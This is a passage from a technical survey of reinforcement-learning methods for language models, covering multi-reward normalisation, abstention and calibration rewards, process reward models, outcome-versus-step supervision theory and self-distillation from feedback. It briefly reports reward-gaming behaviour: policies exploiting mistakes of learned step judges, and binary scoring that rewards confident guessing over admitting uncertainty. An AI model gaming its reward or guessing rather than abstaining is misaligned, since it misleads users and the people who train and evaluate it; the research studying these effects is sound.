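Another experiment gave one reward for a correct mathematics answer and another for an answer of at most 4,000 tokens. A 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.8 per cent on AIME before training, 23.1 per cent after GRPO and 29.4 per cent after GDPO. Both methods made the answers much shorter, but GDPO lost far less accuracy. With either method, the model learned the easy length limit within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell. In a 7-billion-parameter model, halving the weight on length hardly changed the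 result. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. It raised GDPO's AIME score from 53.1 to 57.7 per cent, although the share of answers over the limit also rose, from 0.2 to 12.3 per cent.

The programming experiment comes closest to testing whether a separate score for one kind of failure helps. Liu and colleagues used GDPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model with and without an extra point for programs that compile and don't crash. The table gives percentages.

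| Benchmark | Tests passed, without the extra point | Tests passed, with it | Crashes and compile errors, without | Crashes and compile errors, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 68.3 | 67.8 | 23.5 | 18.8 |
| CodeContests | 65.8 | 65.6 | 13.2 | 2.5 |
| Codeforces | 71.2 | 69.4 | 5.6 | 1.8 |
| TACO | 48.4 | 45.1 | 36.2 | 28.0 |

The extra point reduced the failures it targeted on every benchmark, but the programs passed slightly fewer tests. Presumably, many programs that would have crashed gave wrong answers instead. With GRPO, however, the same extra point raised the share of tests passed on three of the four benchmarks.

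### Conflicting rewards

Normalisation puts the rewards on a common scale, but they can still conflict. In July 2026, Liang, Zhong and colleagues objected in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* that GDPO still adds all the advantages before updating a single policy. If one reward favours long explanations and another favours short ones, they pull the same parameters in opposite directions.

Their method, PRISM, trains one "positive" policy for each reward and one "negative" policy on outputs that do badly on any of them. All of these share a single network and differ in a short learned prefix. At each token, PRISM combines their logits:

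z = α₁z₁ + α₂z₂ + … − γz₋

Here z₁, z₂ and so on come from the positive policies and z₋ from the negative one. A developer can change the weights α after training to favour a different goal.

When Liang and colleagues increased the number of rewards in a tool-calling task from one to three, correctness fell clearly under GDPO but hardly at all under PRISM. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, a 1.5-billion-parameter model gave a correct answer in the required format 28.4 per cent of the time with PRISM and 8.7 per cent with GDPO. Most of that gap came from the format, since the share of correct answers in any format was 33.0 per cent with PRISM and 28.4 per cent with GDPO.

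The benefit was smaller on other models. For Qwen2.5-3B, the overall science score was 69.3 with PRISM, 68.7 with GRPO on the summed rewards and 68.0 with GDPO. The paper also reports an eight-point lead on Qwen2.5-1.5B, but PRISM's GPQA figures seem to have been averaged differently from the others. Averaging them all the same way reduces the lead to 2.6 points. PRISM also needs more compute, since three rewards require four sets of computations for every token.

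### "I don't know" as a separate outcome

Declining to answer also differs from answering wrongly, but a correctness reward gives both zero. Kalai and colleagues point out that a guess therefore never scores lower than "I don't know" and sometimes scores higher. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use right-or-wrong scoring and give no credit for abstaining. *Nature* published a version of their argument in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*.

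They propose subtracting c points for a wrong answer, with +1 for a right one and 0 for "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p − c(1 − p). This is above zero only when

p > c / (1 + c)

A penalty of 1 for a wrong answer makes answering worthwhile above 50 per cent confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75 per cent and a penalty of 9 above 90 per cent. Kalai and colleagues want each test's instructions to include its threshold, so that one model can adapt to all of them.

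Instructions alone did little to make the models of 2025 abstain. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 leading models that they would lose up to 100 points for a wrong answer. The models still abstained less than 1 per cent of the time in most cases, while more than 10 per cent of their answers were wrong.

Training with the penalty worked much better. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on logic puzzles. Without a penalty, about 15 per cent of its answers were wrong. With a penalty of 1, fewer than 2 per cent were wrong, and the model abstained on 60 per cent of hard puzzles but only 10 per cent of easier ones. For a 4-billion-parameter model trained on the harder MATH problems, a penalty of 1 cut wrong answers from 11.4 to 6.25 per cent and correct ones only from 88.6 to 87.6 per cent. A penalty of 10 cut wrong answers to 2.75 per cent,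 but correct ones fell to about 63 per cent.

Other three-valued rewards had similar effects. *TruthRL* (2025) uses +1, 0 and −1. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives abstaining the same score as a correct answer, so a model could get the maximum score by never answering, but the trained model abstained on only 55 per cent of one set of factual questions and 27.5 per cent of GPQA. According to the paper, keeping its confident correct answers was the smallest change in behaviour that earned a high reward.

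### Collapse into abstention

A reward for abstaining can stop a model from learning hard tasks. With a success probability of p = 0.01 and a penalty of 1, an attempt has an expected score of −0.98, so the policy scores higher by abstaining. It then stops producing the rare successes it could have learned from. Once every rollout in a group abstains, GRPO makes no update.

In the puzzle experiment, a penalty of 10 raised abstention on easy puzzles to 97 per cent around step 80, but the rate fell back to 10 per cent by step 300. With a penalty of 20, the model eventually abstained on everything. Training can fail to reach the right behaviour even when the scoring rule favours it. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) analyses this kind of collapse and presents it as a caveat to Kalai and colleagues' proposal.

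GRPO's division by the standard deviation makes the problem worse. Suppose four rollouts in a group abstain and receive 0, while the other four are wrong and receive a penalty of −c. The mean reward is −c/2 and the standard deviation is c/2, so the advantages are +1 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, whatever the value of c. A penalty of 0.1 therefore pushes the model towards abstention as strongly as a penalty of 10. *KARL* (2026) finds that, among the groups that affect how a model learns to abstain, those with only wrong answers and abstentions dominate.

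*EchoSpec* (2026) observed the result in search agents trained with a penalty of 0.1. That penalty should make answering worthwhile above 9 per cent confidence, but within 50 steps the agents abstained on 61 to 79 per cent of the questions they had enough information to answer. Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation restored control over the penalty. For their puzzle experiment, Mohamadi and colleagues used Dr. GRPO, which omits the division.

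*TIAR* (2026) instead varies the reward for abstaining with the success rate in the group, from +1 when every attempt fails to −1 when every attempt succeeds. This discourages abstaining on easy questions, but it gives the policy an even stronger incentive to abstain where successes are rare.

### Rewarding stated confidence

A model can also keep answering and state how confident it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combine the correctness reward with a Brier score, which penalises the squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome. If q is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

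reward = y − (q − y)²

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same formula from abstention scoring. For a threshold t, a correct answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one −t and an abstention 0, which is Kalai and colleagues' rule multiplied by 1 − t. The model's answer counts only when q is above t, and is otherwise scored as an abstention. Averaging the score over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives qy − q²/2, which is half the reward above.

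The expected reward reaches its maximum, p², when q equals the true success rate p. An honest attempt at a hard problem therefore never has a negative expected reward, although at p = 0.01 it gains only 0.0001. This holds only if correctness has enough weight. If the correctness term has weight w, the best expected reward becomes wp − p(1 − p), which is negative whenever p is below 1 − w. A deliberate non-answer with a stated confidence of zero is then the better choice, because it scores 0.

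*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) reports a collapse of this kind. A 4-billion-parameter model abstained 3 per cent of the time before training and about 99 per cent after training with a Brier or logarithmic score. Another variant of the logarithmic score kept abstention below 1 per cent. Mohamadi and colleagues also compared their fixed penalties with a model trained to state its confidence and allowed to answer only when that confidence was above the relevant threshold. The two approaches did equally well when errors lost no points, but the fixed penalties gave better scores when errors did lose points.

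## The case for scoring each step

A stated confidence, like a score for a kind of failure, still applies to the whole output, but most wrong outputs contain many correct steps. In the median task, for example, a correctness reward penalises the correct lines of a failed program along with its bug. Supporters of step scoring want to penalise the steps that contain the error. They use a process reward, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes as a sum of one reward per step. A step can be a line of algebra, a paragraph of reasoning or an agent's action. A model that scores steps is called a process reward model.

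Emadi (2026) points out in *The Critical Horizon* that if each correct step earns one point, a 100-step solution whose steps are each right 99 per cent of the time earns 99 points on average, yet usually contains an error. A policy trained on those points learns to write solutions that are mostly correct but still fail.

### Where step scores come from

People are the most direct source of step labels. In 2023 Lightman and colleagues released PRM800K, a collection of human judgements on single steps of mathematical solutions, and showed that step labels can improve reasoning. Human labels are expensive, so later researchers looked for substitutes.

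Math-Shepherd (2024) scores a step by keeping the solution up to that point, having a model complete it several times, and measuring how often the completions reach the correct answer. With ten steps and eight completions per step, labelling one solution takes 80 extra completions. The method also works poorly when success is rare, because all eight completions usually fail and good and bad steps then get the same score. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, add that a step may be wrong even if the model can still reach the correct answer from it, since the model can recover from a mistake.

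PRIME (2025) needs only outcome labels. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) describes the idea: train a model to judge complete outputs, then use its log-probabilities as rewards for the parts. The judge is itself a language model φ, and its score for an output is

β log(π_φ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

The log-probability of an output is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so this score splits into one term per token, and each term becomes that token's reward. But the outcome labels constrain only the sum, so individual terms can be wrong.

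ProcessBench tests whether step judges can find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. Its F1 score combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on sound ones. The table gives results that Fan and colleagues collected.

| Judge | Source of labels | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on PRM800K | People | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on Math-Shepherd | Completions | 28.9 |
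| EurusPRM, first stage (from PRIME) | Outcomes | 34.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Completions and a stronger model | 78.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, prompted to check each step | None | 63.8 |

The first two judges share a base model, and the one trained on human labels scored nearly twice as high as the other. But a newer model with no training as a judge beat both, so models that can already read a proof critically now provide some of what the labels did.

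### Rewarding progress

The reward for a step can also be the change it makes to the probability of success. Setlur and colleagues used such rewards in *Rewarding Progress* (2024). Suppose a shop cuts a price by 20 per cent, adds 10 per cent tax and charges 88 euros. The policy has to find the original price. The success probabilities below are made up.

| Step | Probability of success afterwards | Change |
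|---|---|---|
| (Problem alone) | 0.3 | – |
| 1. Call the original price x | 0.3 | 0 |
| 2. Write the final price as 0.8 × 1.1 × x | 0.5 | +0.2 |
| 3. Work out 0.8 × 1.1 as 0.9 | 0.1 | −0.4 |
| 4. Set 0.9x equal to 88 | 0.1 | 0 |

Scoring each step penalises only the third. The fourth step builds on the third's mistake but doesn't make things worse, and the second earns credit even though the solution fails. A correctness reward would have penalised all four steps equally.

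The policy then answers 97.78 instead of 100, which lowers the probability of success from 0.1 to 0. With that last change of −0.1, the changes add up to −0.3. For any solution, the intermediate probabilities cancel and leave

sum of changes = r − p

where r is the correctness reward and p the probability of success at the start. This is the ordinary advantage with the success rate as its baseline. Progress rewards therefore keep the total and only divide it differently among the steps.

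Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that if each step is rewarded for progress, meaning the change it makes to the probability of success, the policy that earns the most reward also succeeds most often. This holds whichever policy supplies the probabilities, so a trainer can estimate them from a stronger model's completions when the policy being trained would almost never succeed. Errors in the estimates weaken the guarantee, especially for longer solutions.

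Rewarding each step with the probability of success after it, rather than the change in that probability, can favour the wrong policy. For example, a two-step solution might begin with a guess or a calculation. The guess is right on 60 per cent of problems, whatever the second step is. The calculation currently succeeds 10 per cent of the time, but the policy could learn to finish it correctly every time. If each step is rewarded with the success probability after it, and the first-step estimates are held fixed, the guess scores 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 and a perfect calculation only 0.1 + 1 = 1.1. Under progress rewards, the guess scores 0.6 − p and the perfect calculation 1 − p, where p is the probability of success before the first step, so the calculation scores higher. Jia and colleagues prove that such failures can lose at least a third of the maximum reward.

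Estimating these probabilities requires restarting many times from the middle of a solution. Software can restart a text from any point, but *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* rejects the approach for robots because they cannot return to an earlier state at will.

### Whether outcome labels are enough

Many researchers assumed that learning from outcomes alone must be far harder than learning from step labels. Jia and colleagues dispute this. They consider n recorded attempts of H steps each. Every step has a hidden reward, and the learner sees only the total. It finds step rewards whose sums best match the totals, by least squares, and passes them to an algorithm that expects step rewards. For any policy π, the error in its estimated value is at most on the order of

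H^(3/2) × √(C log(|R|/δ) / n)

where |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one, and δ is the accepted chance that the bound fails. C measures coverage. It is the largest ratio, over all situations and actions, between how often π meets them and how often the recorded attempts do.

Suppose each attempt consists of 20 random yes-or-no choices, and each situation depends only on the step number. Any particular choice at a given step appears in half of the attempts, so C is 2. A particular sequence of 20 choices appears only about once in a million attempts, but the theorem requires only the single choices to be common.

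This is surprising, because a fit could overrate one step and underrate a later one, and the errors would cancel in the total. But many attempts pass through the same intermediate situation with different beginnings and endings. The errors can cancel in all of these combinations only if the error accumulated before that situation is nearly the same for every beginning.

*When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* (Ren and Xie, 2026) compares how many attempts a learner needs with each kind of reward to come within ε of the best policy. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a learner that sees only the total reward for each H-step attempt needs on the order of H⁴/ε² attempts. With a reward for each step, it needs on the order of H³/ε², which is fewer by a factor of H.

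Language models fit these assumptions badly. If a "situation" is the whole text so far, correctness can count as a reward for the last step, so the outcome is a sum of step rewards. But then different texts never share a situation and, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge, C becomes the ratio for whole sequences, which can grow exponentially with length. If a situation is a summary, such as the equation reached so far, C can stay small, but success may require every step to be right, which would make the outcome a product of step rewards rather than a sum.

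The product of the step scores can be exponentially harder to learn from than the separate scores. Suppose a lock has 20 two-way switches and opens only when all are set correctly. Someone who sees only random settings and whether each one opened the lock learns almost nothing until it opens. If each switch is also marked right or wrong, a single attempt reveals the full combination. Ren and Xie prove a bound for problems of this kind. It implies that 20 steps require about 262,000 attempts to bring the expected shortfall below one eighth, even with C at most 2. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu found a similar gap for a learner that can query a verifier. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, show that an exponential gap can arise with only two steps if the reward depends in a suitable nonlinear way on many features.

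According to a theorem in Guo's doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), learning a verifier, not a policy, takes more examples when reasoning chains are labelled only at the end than when every step is labelled. For chains of n steps, end labels require on the order of n/log n times as many examples, which is about 6.7 times for 20 steps and 21.7 times for 100. The gap exists only if different ways of reasoning can produce the same distribution of final answers. The proof compares n generators that succeed equally often but are each weak at a different step, so their success rates don't reveal which step is weak.

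The exact size of this gap is uncertain. Guo's main text bounds the error for each kind of label, and both bounds are proportional to n/T times a logarithm, where T is the number of examples. Setting the bounds equal implies that both kinds of label need about the same number of examples, so the n/log n ratio must come from the separate argument about hidden weak steps. In an experiment on MATH, end labels required 4.8 times as many examples as step labels. The formula predicts 5.4 for chains of the experiment's average length, or 4.1 after allowing for mistakes in the step labels.

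Emadi studies how fast an outcome loses information about early steps. At each later step, good and bad beginnings lead to more similar situations, and only a fraction η of the difference survives. With n attempts and a signal of strength Δ², outcomes can identify the quality of a step up to about

log(nΔ²) / log(1/η)

steps before the end. For n = 10,000, Δ² = 0.2 and η = 0.85, that is 47 steps, and doubling n adds only four. Nor does a larger group of rollouts help much if their results are correlated. With a correlation of 0.1, any number of rollouts is worth at most ten independent ones.

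A weak signal about early steps can be harmless. If good and bad early steps lead to success equally often under the current policy, changing an early step alone doesn't yet improve the success rate. The weak signal matters when a better policy could build on the good step, as with the lock, where one correct switch is nearly worthless until the others are right.

| Result | What the learner must find | Main assumptions | Cost of having only outcome labels |
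|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues | A good policy | Step rewards add up; C is small | At most polynomial in H |
| Ren and Xie, sums | A good policy | The same | A factor of H |
| Ren and Xie, products | A good policy | Every step must succeed; C is small | Up to 2^H attempts |
| Guo | A verifier | Different reasoning can give the same answers | A factor of about n/log n |
| Emadi | The quality of an early step | Later steps blur earlier differences | Exponential in the distance to the end |

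These results are consistent. Jia and colleagues ignore polynomial factors, and both H and n/log n are small enough to be ignored with them. The exponential factors arise where rewards are multiplied together or coverage is poor. Emadi places the blurring model outside Jia and colleagues' theorem because its coverage is poor, with C growing exponentially in the number of steps. For language models, much therefore depends on how often different rollouts reach the same intermediate result.

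Learners also benefit from seeing complete correct solutions. *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of simple next-token rules, a learner that sees every intermediate token needs a number of examples that does not grow with the length of the chain. This result applies to imitation, so someone has to supply the correct chains.

### Keeping the final check in charge

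A policy can learn to exploit the mistakes of a learned step judge, which is why DeepSeek avoided such judges. Some methods from 2026 therefore use step scores only where they cannot override the verifier's result.

Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, apply ordinary GRPO whenever a group contains both correct and incorrect rollouts. They turn to a process reward model only when every rollout fails. Each step j of a failed solution with S steps then receives the sum of its own score and all later ones:

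c_j = r_j + r_{j+1} + … + r_S

VeriGate normalizes each step's sum by subtracting the mean of the sums across all steps in the group and dividing by their standard deviation. It uses the result as the advantage for every token in that step.

Agrawal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems. The table gives its accuracy in per cent, averaged over six benchmarks.

| Training | Average accuracy |
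|---|---|
| GRPO | 24.8 |
| Dr. GRPO | 26.6 |
| Product of step scores as the reward, all groups | 10.0 |
| Product of step scores as the reward, all-fail groups only | 26.7 |
| VeriGate's step advantages, all groups | 21.7 |
| VeriGate without the later scores | 25.3 |
| VeriGate | 27.8 |

Using the judge only on groups where every output failed mattered more than how its scores entered the update. With this restriction, even the crude product of scores worked, though without it the product cut accuracy to less than half of GRPO's.

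The gain over GRPO is 3.0 points for this model and 1.6 for a 7-billion-parameter one. Agrawal and colleagues report improvements of about 20 and 12 per cent, which are averages of the relative change on each benchmark. About 70 per cent of the larger model's average comes from solving three AIME problems instead of two. On a set of prompts that still earned no reward after a full pass of GRPO, the success rate stayed close to zero under VeriGate too.

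VeriGate's sums also favour early steps, so part of a step's penalty depends on its position rather than its errors. If every solution in a group has four steps and the judge gives every step 0.5, the sums from first to last are 2, 1.5, 1 and 0.5, and the advantages are +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34.

*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines step scores with the outcome advantage, but centres the scores of incorrect solutions by subtracting their mean. Three wrong solutions with step scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 would get bonuses of +0.3, 0 and −0.3. This ranks the wrong solutions without raising their average reward.

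The final check remains useful even when the step checker is exact. Lean, a programming language for formal proofs, accepts or rejects each tactic, a command that carries out part of a proof. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) finds that only the combination of tactic and outcome rewards improves results consistently across benchmarks. With tactic rewards alone, even the tactic reward levelled off during training. A valid tactic can still fail to advance the proof, so training needs to reward finished proofs as well as valid tactics.

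### Step checking learned from outcomes

A judge can learn to check steps without step labels to train on. In September 2026 Fan and colleagues introduced TIPS, which trains the judge rather than the policy. The judge reads a problem and a proposed solution, reasons in writing, labels each step as valid or invalid, and predicts whether the solution is correct. It gets a reward of 1 if that prediction is right and 0 otherwise, regardless of its step labels. GRPO then applies the same advantage to everything the judge wrote, so training makes careful checking more likely if it leads to better verdicts.

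The judge also earns rewards more easily than a policy does on a hard problem, because a random verdict is right half the time when correct and incorrect solutions are equally common.

With 3,200 labelled solutions, Qwen3-4B-Thinking's score on ProcessBench rose from 60.3 to 85.2. The 72-billion-parameter judge scored 78.3, GPT-5.4 scored 79.4, and OpenAI's older o1-mini scored 87.9. Qwen3-4B-Instruct rose from 63.8 to 77.7. Two earlier methods that derive step scores from outcome labels used 197,000 labelled solutions and reached 45.3 and 41.5 on the same Instruct model.

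The written reasoning was essential. When Fan and colleagues asked the Instruct model for labels without reasoning, training improved the model's step checking by 0.7 points, compared with 13.9 with reasoning, and made its final verdicts worse. The model's label-only outputs hardly varied, so GRPO had little to compare.

Fan and colleagues support their explanation with a lower bound on how much the reasoning reveals about the validity of the steps:

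information about steps ≥ H(D | R) − H(e) − H(D | Y, R)

Here D is whether the solution is correct, R is the model's internal representation before it reasons, Y is the set of true step labels and e is the judge's error rate. The first term is the uncertainty about D before reasoning, the second is the entropy of whether the judge's verdict is wrong, given error rate e, and the third is the uncertainty about D that remains when the step labels are known. If the solution is equally likely to be right or wrong before reasoning, the judge is wrong 10 per cent of the time and the step labels fully determine D, the reasoning must contain at least 0.53 bits of information about the steps.

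That is too little to explain the result. The bound cannot exceed 1 bit, because the verdict has only two values. A judge could meet the bound by knowing that some step is wrong without knowing which. Finding the first error in a ten-step solution, or reporting that there is none, can take up to 3.5 bits. The ability to locate errors probably comes from the starting model, which could already find them fairly well.

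Results on other models support this. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's verdicts improved quickly, but its step checking peaked early and then declined, apparently because it had learned to recognise bad solutions without tracing the error. A version of the model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning improved at both tasks and then held steady. Gains were smaller on agent tasks, where an attempt can fail because the agent left something out, even though no single step is clearly wrong. Qwen3-4B-Thinking's accuracy at finding the first error on these tasks rose only from 43.7 to 49.1 per cent.

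Better step checking only slightly improved the choice among finished answers. Fan and colleagues had judges pick one of eight solutions that a 7-billion-parameter model wrote for each problem. The trained Qwen3-4B-Thinking picked a correct one 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 72.8 per cent before training and 67.8 per cent for a majority vote.

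## The case for explaining failures in words

A step score can locate an error but not explain it. When a median function crashes on an empty list, Python reports the kind of error and the line where it occurred, and a good test program adds the input that caused it. A programmer who reads that report usually knows what to fix. A correctness reward reduces the report to a 0. Supporters of written feedback want to train on the report itself, because language models can already read error messages and often correct a program after seeing one.

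The policy gradient needs numbers, so it cannot use a written explanation directly. A developer can paste the error message into the prompt and ask for another attempt, but this fixes only one program and does not change the model's parameters. Users also want a correct program the first time, before there is any error message. Training therefore has to use error messages to change what the model writes when the prompt does not contain one.

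### A copy of the model that sees the feedback

In January 2026 Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, proposed a method called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, or SDPO. Distillation means training one model to match another's predictions. Here the other model is a self-teacher, the policy itself with extra information in its prompt. One training step works as follows:

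1. The policy samples a group of rollouts for a prompt.
2. A test program runs each rollout and returns feedback, such as an error message and the input that caused it.
3. The self-teacher, with the feedback in its prompt, recomputes the probability of every token in the original rollout. It doesn't write a new answer.
4. The training software changes the parameters so that the policy's probabilities, computed without the feedback, move towards the self-teacher's.

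The third step is fast because a model can process all the tokens of an existing text in parallel. If another rollout in the group passed its tests, the self-teacher's prompt includes that program as a sample solution. If no rollout passed, the prompt includes the error output instead.

Let x be the prompt, f the feedback and y_{<t} the tokens written before position t. The advantage of a possible next token v is

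A_t(v) = log [ π(v | x, f, y_{<t}) / π(v | x, y_{<t}) ]

This value is positive if the feedback makes v more likely, negative if it makes v less likely, and zero if it makes no difference. Unlike a GRPO advantage, it varies from token to token and covers tokens that the policy did not sample. To save memory, SDPO computes it for the 100 most likely tokens and treats the rest as a single token.

Using these advantages amounts to minimising the KL divergence between the policy and the self-teacher at each position. For stability, Hübotter and colleagues replaced the KL divergence with the symmetric Jensen–Shannon divergence. They also made the self-teacher's parameters change more slowly than the policy's. Without this, training eventually diverged, and the best accuracy was 36.1 per cent instead of about 50.

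### A crash on an empty list

Suppose that all eight rollouts for the median task fail, and that one of them is this program:

```
def median(xs):
    s = sorted(xs)
    n = len(s)
    m = n // 2
    if n % 2:
        return s[m]
    return (s[m - 1] + s[m]) / 2
```

For an empty list, n and m are both 0, so the last line looks up an item that doesn't exist, and Python reports "IndexError: list index out of range". GRPO learns nothing from this group. Under SDPO, the self-teacher's prompt contains this error message and the empty list. The table shows what might happen at two places in the program, using made-up probabilities (in per cent).

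| Place in the program | Possible next token | Without feedback | With feedback | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the `sorted` line | `n` (sampled) | 90 | 30 | −1.10 |
| After the `sorted` line | `if` | 5 | 65 | +2.56 |
| In the last line | `/` (sampled) | 98 | 97 | −0.01 |

The update makes the policy more likely to start writing a check for an empty list and hardly affects the line that correctly averages the two middle values. This works only if the self-teacher can infer from the message that a check belongs there. If it can't, the advantages are wrong, and SDPO has no separate reward to correct them.

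### SDPO's results in programming

Hübotter and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on LiveCodeBench v6, a set of 131 programming contest problems. They used a random half of each problem's tests for training and all of them for evaluation. The model solved 48.8 per cent of the problems after training with SDPO, 41.2 per cent after training with GRPO and 27.9 per cent before either. SDPO also reached GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter of the rollouts.

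SDPO uses richer information than GRPO and assigns credit token by token. To separate the effects of these two differences, Hübotter and colleagues averaged SDPO's advantages over each rollout, so that every token in it got the same value. This version still beat GRPO, but by less than full SDPO did, so both differences helped.

They also varied the contents of the self-teacher's prompt. The table gives the policy's accuracy in per cent after at most 60 training steps.

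| Feedback in the self-teacher's prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Error output | 39.9 |
| A passing program from the same group | 42.6 |
| Both sources | 48.3 |
| Both sources and the failed attempt | 44.5 |

With error output as its only feedback, SDPO scored no higher than GRPO's final score, although GRPO trained for longer. Much of SDPO's lead thus depended on the policy's own correct programs, which a correctness reward also identifies. Repeating the failed attempt in the prompt worsened results because it biased the self-teacher towards the same approach.

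SDPO's advantage over GRPO grew with model size. SDPO was only slightly better on the smallest Qwen3 models and worse on Qwen2.5-1.5B, which fits the idea that weak models can't make much use of feedback.

In another experiment, Hübotter and colleagues tested SDPO on nine problems that Qwen3-8B had less than a 3 per cent chance of solving in 64 attempts. The model trained on one problem at a time, learning from each failed attempt until it found a solution. To reach a 22 per cent chance of a solution, SDPO needed about a third as many attempts as repeated sampling or a long conversation that kept earlier feedback in the prompt. After 2,750 attempts, SDPO had found a solution in 53.2 per cent of cases, compared with 41.5 per cent for repeated sampling and 35.6 per cent for the conversation.

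A correctness reward could not have helped before the first success. On most of the hard problems, the self-teacher's initial attempts all failed, so the eventual solutions must have come from many small corrections. The sample is small, however, and includes only problems that at least one of the methods solved.

### Training on the revised answer

In their main method, Song and colleagues, whose √p limit on the signal from rare successes appeared earlier, have the policy write an answer, receive a written critique and write a second answer with the critique in its prompt. Training then makes the second answer more likely when the policy sees only the original prompt. Unlike SDPO, which reweights the tokens of the failed attempt, this method trains on a new answer, which a verifier or judge scores before it affects the policy.

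Song and colleagues use the average score of the first answers as the baseline for the revised answers, so the update fades only when the first answers become reliable. Suppose one of eight first answers is correct, but all eight revised answers are. Each revised answer then gets an advantage of 0.875. If the baseline were the average score of the revised answers, every advantage would be zero, even though the policy still fails seven times in eight without help.

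A second method adds an ordinary imitation loss for predicting the critique, so the policy learns from the critique even when its revised answer is wrong. The table gives first-answer accuracy, in per cent, for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

| Task | Before training | GRPO | Training on revised answers | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
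| Binary Matrix | 0.1 | 12.5 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path | 3.4 | 38.5 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH-500 | 37.6 | 52.6 | 54.8 | 56.7 |

The gains are very large on puzzles but only 2 to 4 points on MATH-500. Training with GRPO on both answers in the conversation reached 95.0 per cent on Binary Matrix but was no better than ordinary GRPO on the other two puzzles.

In another test, Song and colleagues replaced the critique with a sentence stating only whether the answer was correct, and training on revised answers worked less well. The critique therefore contained useful information beyond whether the answer was correct. But unlike SDPO, which needs no outside model, their method used a critic with 235 billion parameters, about 30 times the size of the policy, so some of that information probably came from the larger model's knowledge.

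### The programming test repeated on new problems

Hübotter and colleagues held back tests but not problems when they evaluated SDPO, which was a serious weakness because the policy had already trained on every problem in the evaluation. In October 2026, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment but reserved half of the problems for evaluation (*Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*). They trained three models for 200 steps, with four runs for each method. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points.

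| Model | SDPO, trained problems with new tests | SDPO, new problems | GRPO, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +18.4 | −2.5 | +3.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.2 | −0.5 | +4.9 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +16.7 | −9.9 | +2.6 |

SDPO's programs also passed new tests for the problems it had trained on, so it had not just fitted the training tests. But what it learned did not carry over to other problems. On Qwen3-14B it also produced fewer distinct programs per training problem than GRPO, which suggests that it had memorised particular solutions.

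Adhinarta and colleagues reproduced SDPO's lead on the training problems after 80 steps, roughly where the original comparison stopped, but GRPO overtook SDPO on both Qwen3 models at about step 160. GRPO's own gains on new problems were modest, and a training set of about 65 problems is unusually easy to memorise. SDPO might do better with a larger training set, but the original results are no longer evidence that it makes a model better at programming in general.

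Adhinarta and colleagues found a similar pattern in science questions and tool use. They trained Qwen3-8B on one subject at a time and tested it on all five. In these tasks, the self-teacher received a correct rollout from the same group instead of an error message. "Other subjects" is the average change in points on the four subjects the model was not trained on.

| Training subject | Accuracy before | SDPO, same subject | GRPO, same subject | SDPO, other subjects | GRPO, other subjects |
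|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 30.5 | 52.5 | 51.0 | −12.8 | +1.2 |
| Chemistry | 41.3 | 77.7 | 68.9 | −16.6 | +1.6 |
| Materials | 59.0 | 73.5 | 76.2 | −7.1 | +1.2 |
| Physics | 59.2 | 73.1 | 72.4 | −12.5 | +0.9 |
| Tool use | 57.9 | 53.5 | 66.3 | +0.9 | −2.1 |

The two methods did about equally well on average within a subject, and SDPO learned faster at first. But training with SDPO on any of the four sciences clearly hurt performance outside that subject. Hübotter and colleagues had reported that SDPO preserved other abilities slightly better than GRPO, but they tested a model trained on programming and used different benchmarks.

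### The direction of the update

Adhinarta and colleagues also measured where SDPO's first update points. Let g be the direction of the update and J the expected reward on new problems. For a small step size η, the change in J is approximately

η ⟨∇J, g⟩

where the angle brackets stand for the dot product. The step helps on new problems only if this is positive, so the cosine of the angle between g and ∇J is a quick test of whether a method teaches something general. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and negative when the step does harm.

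| Model | GRPO | SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +0.121 ± 0.011 | −0.167 ± 0.063 |
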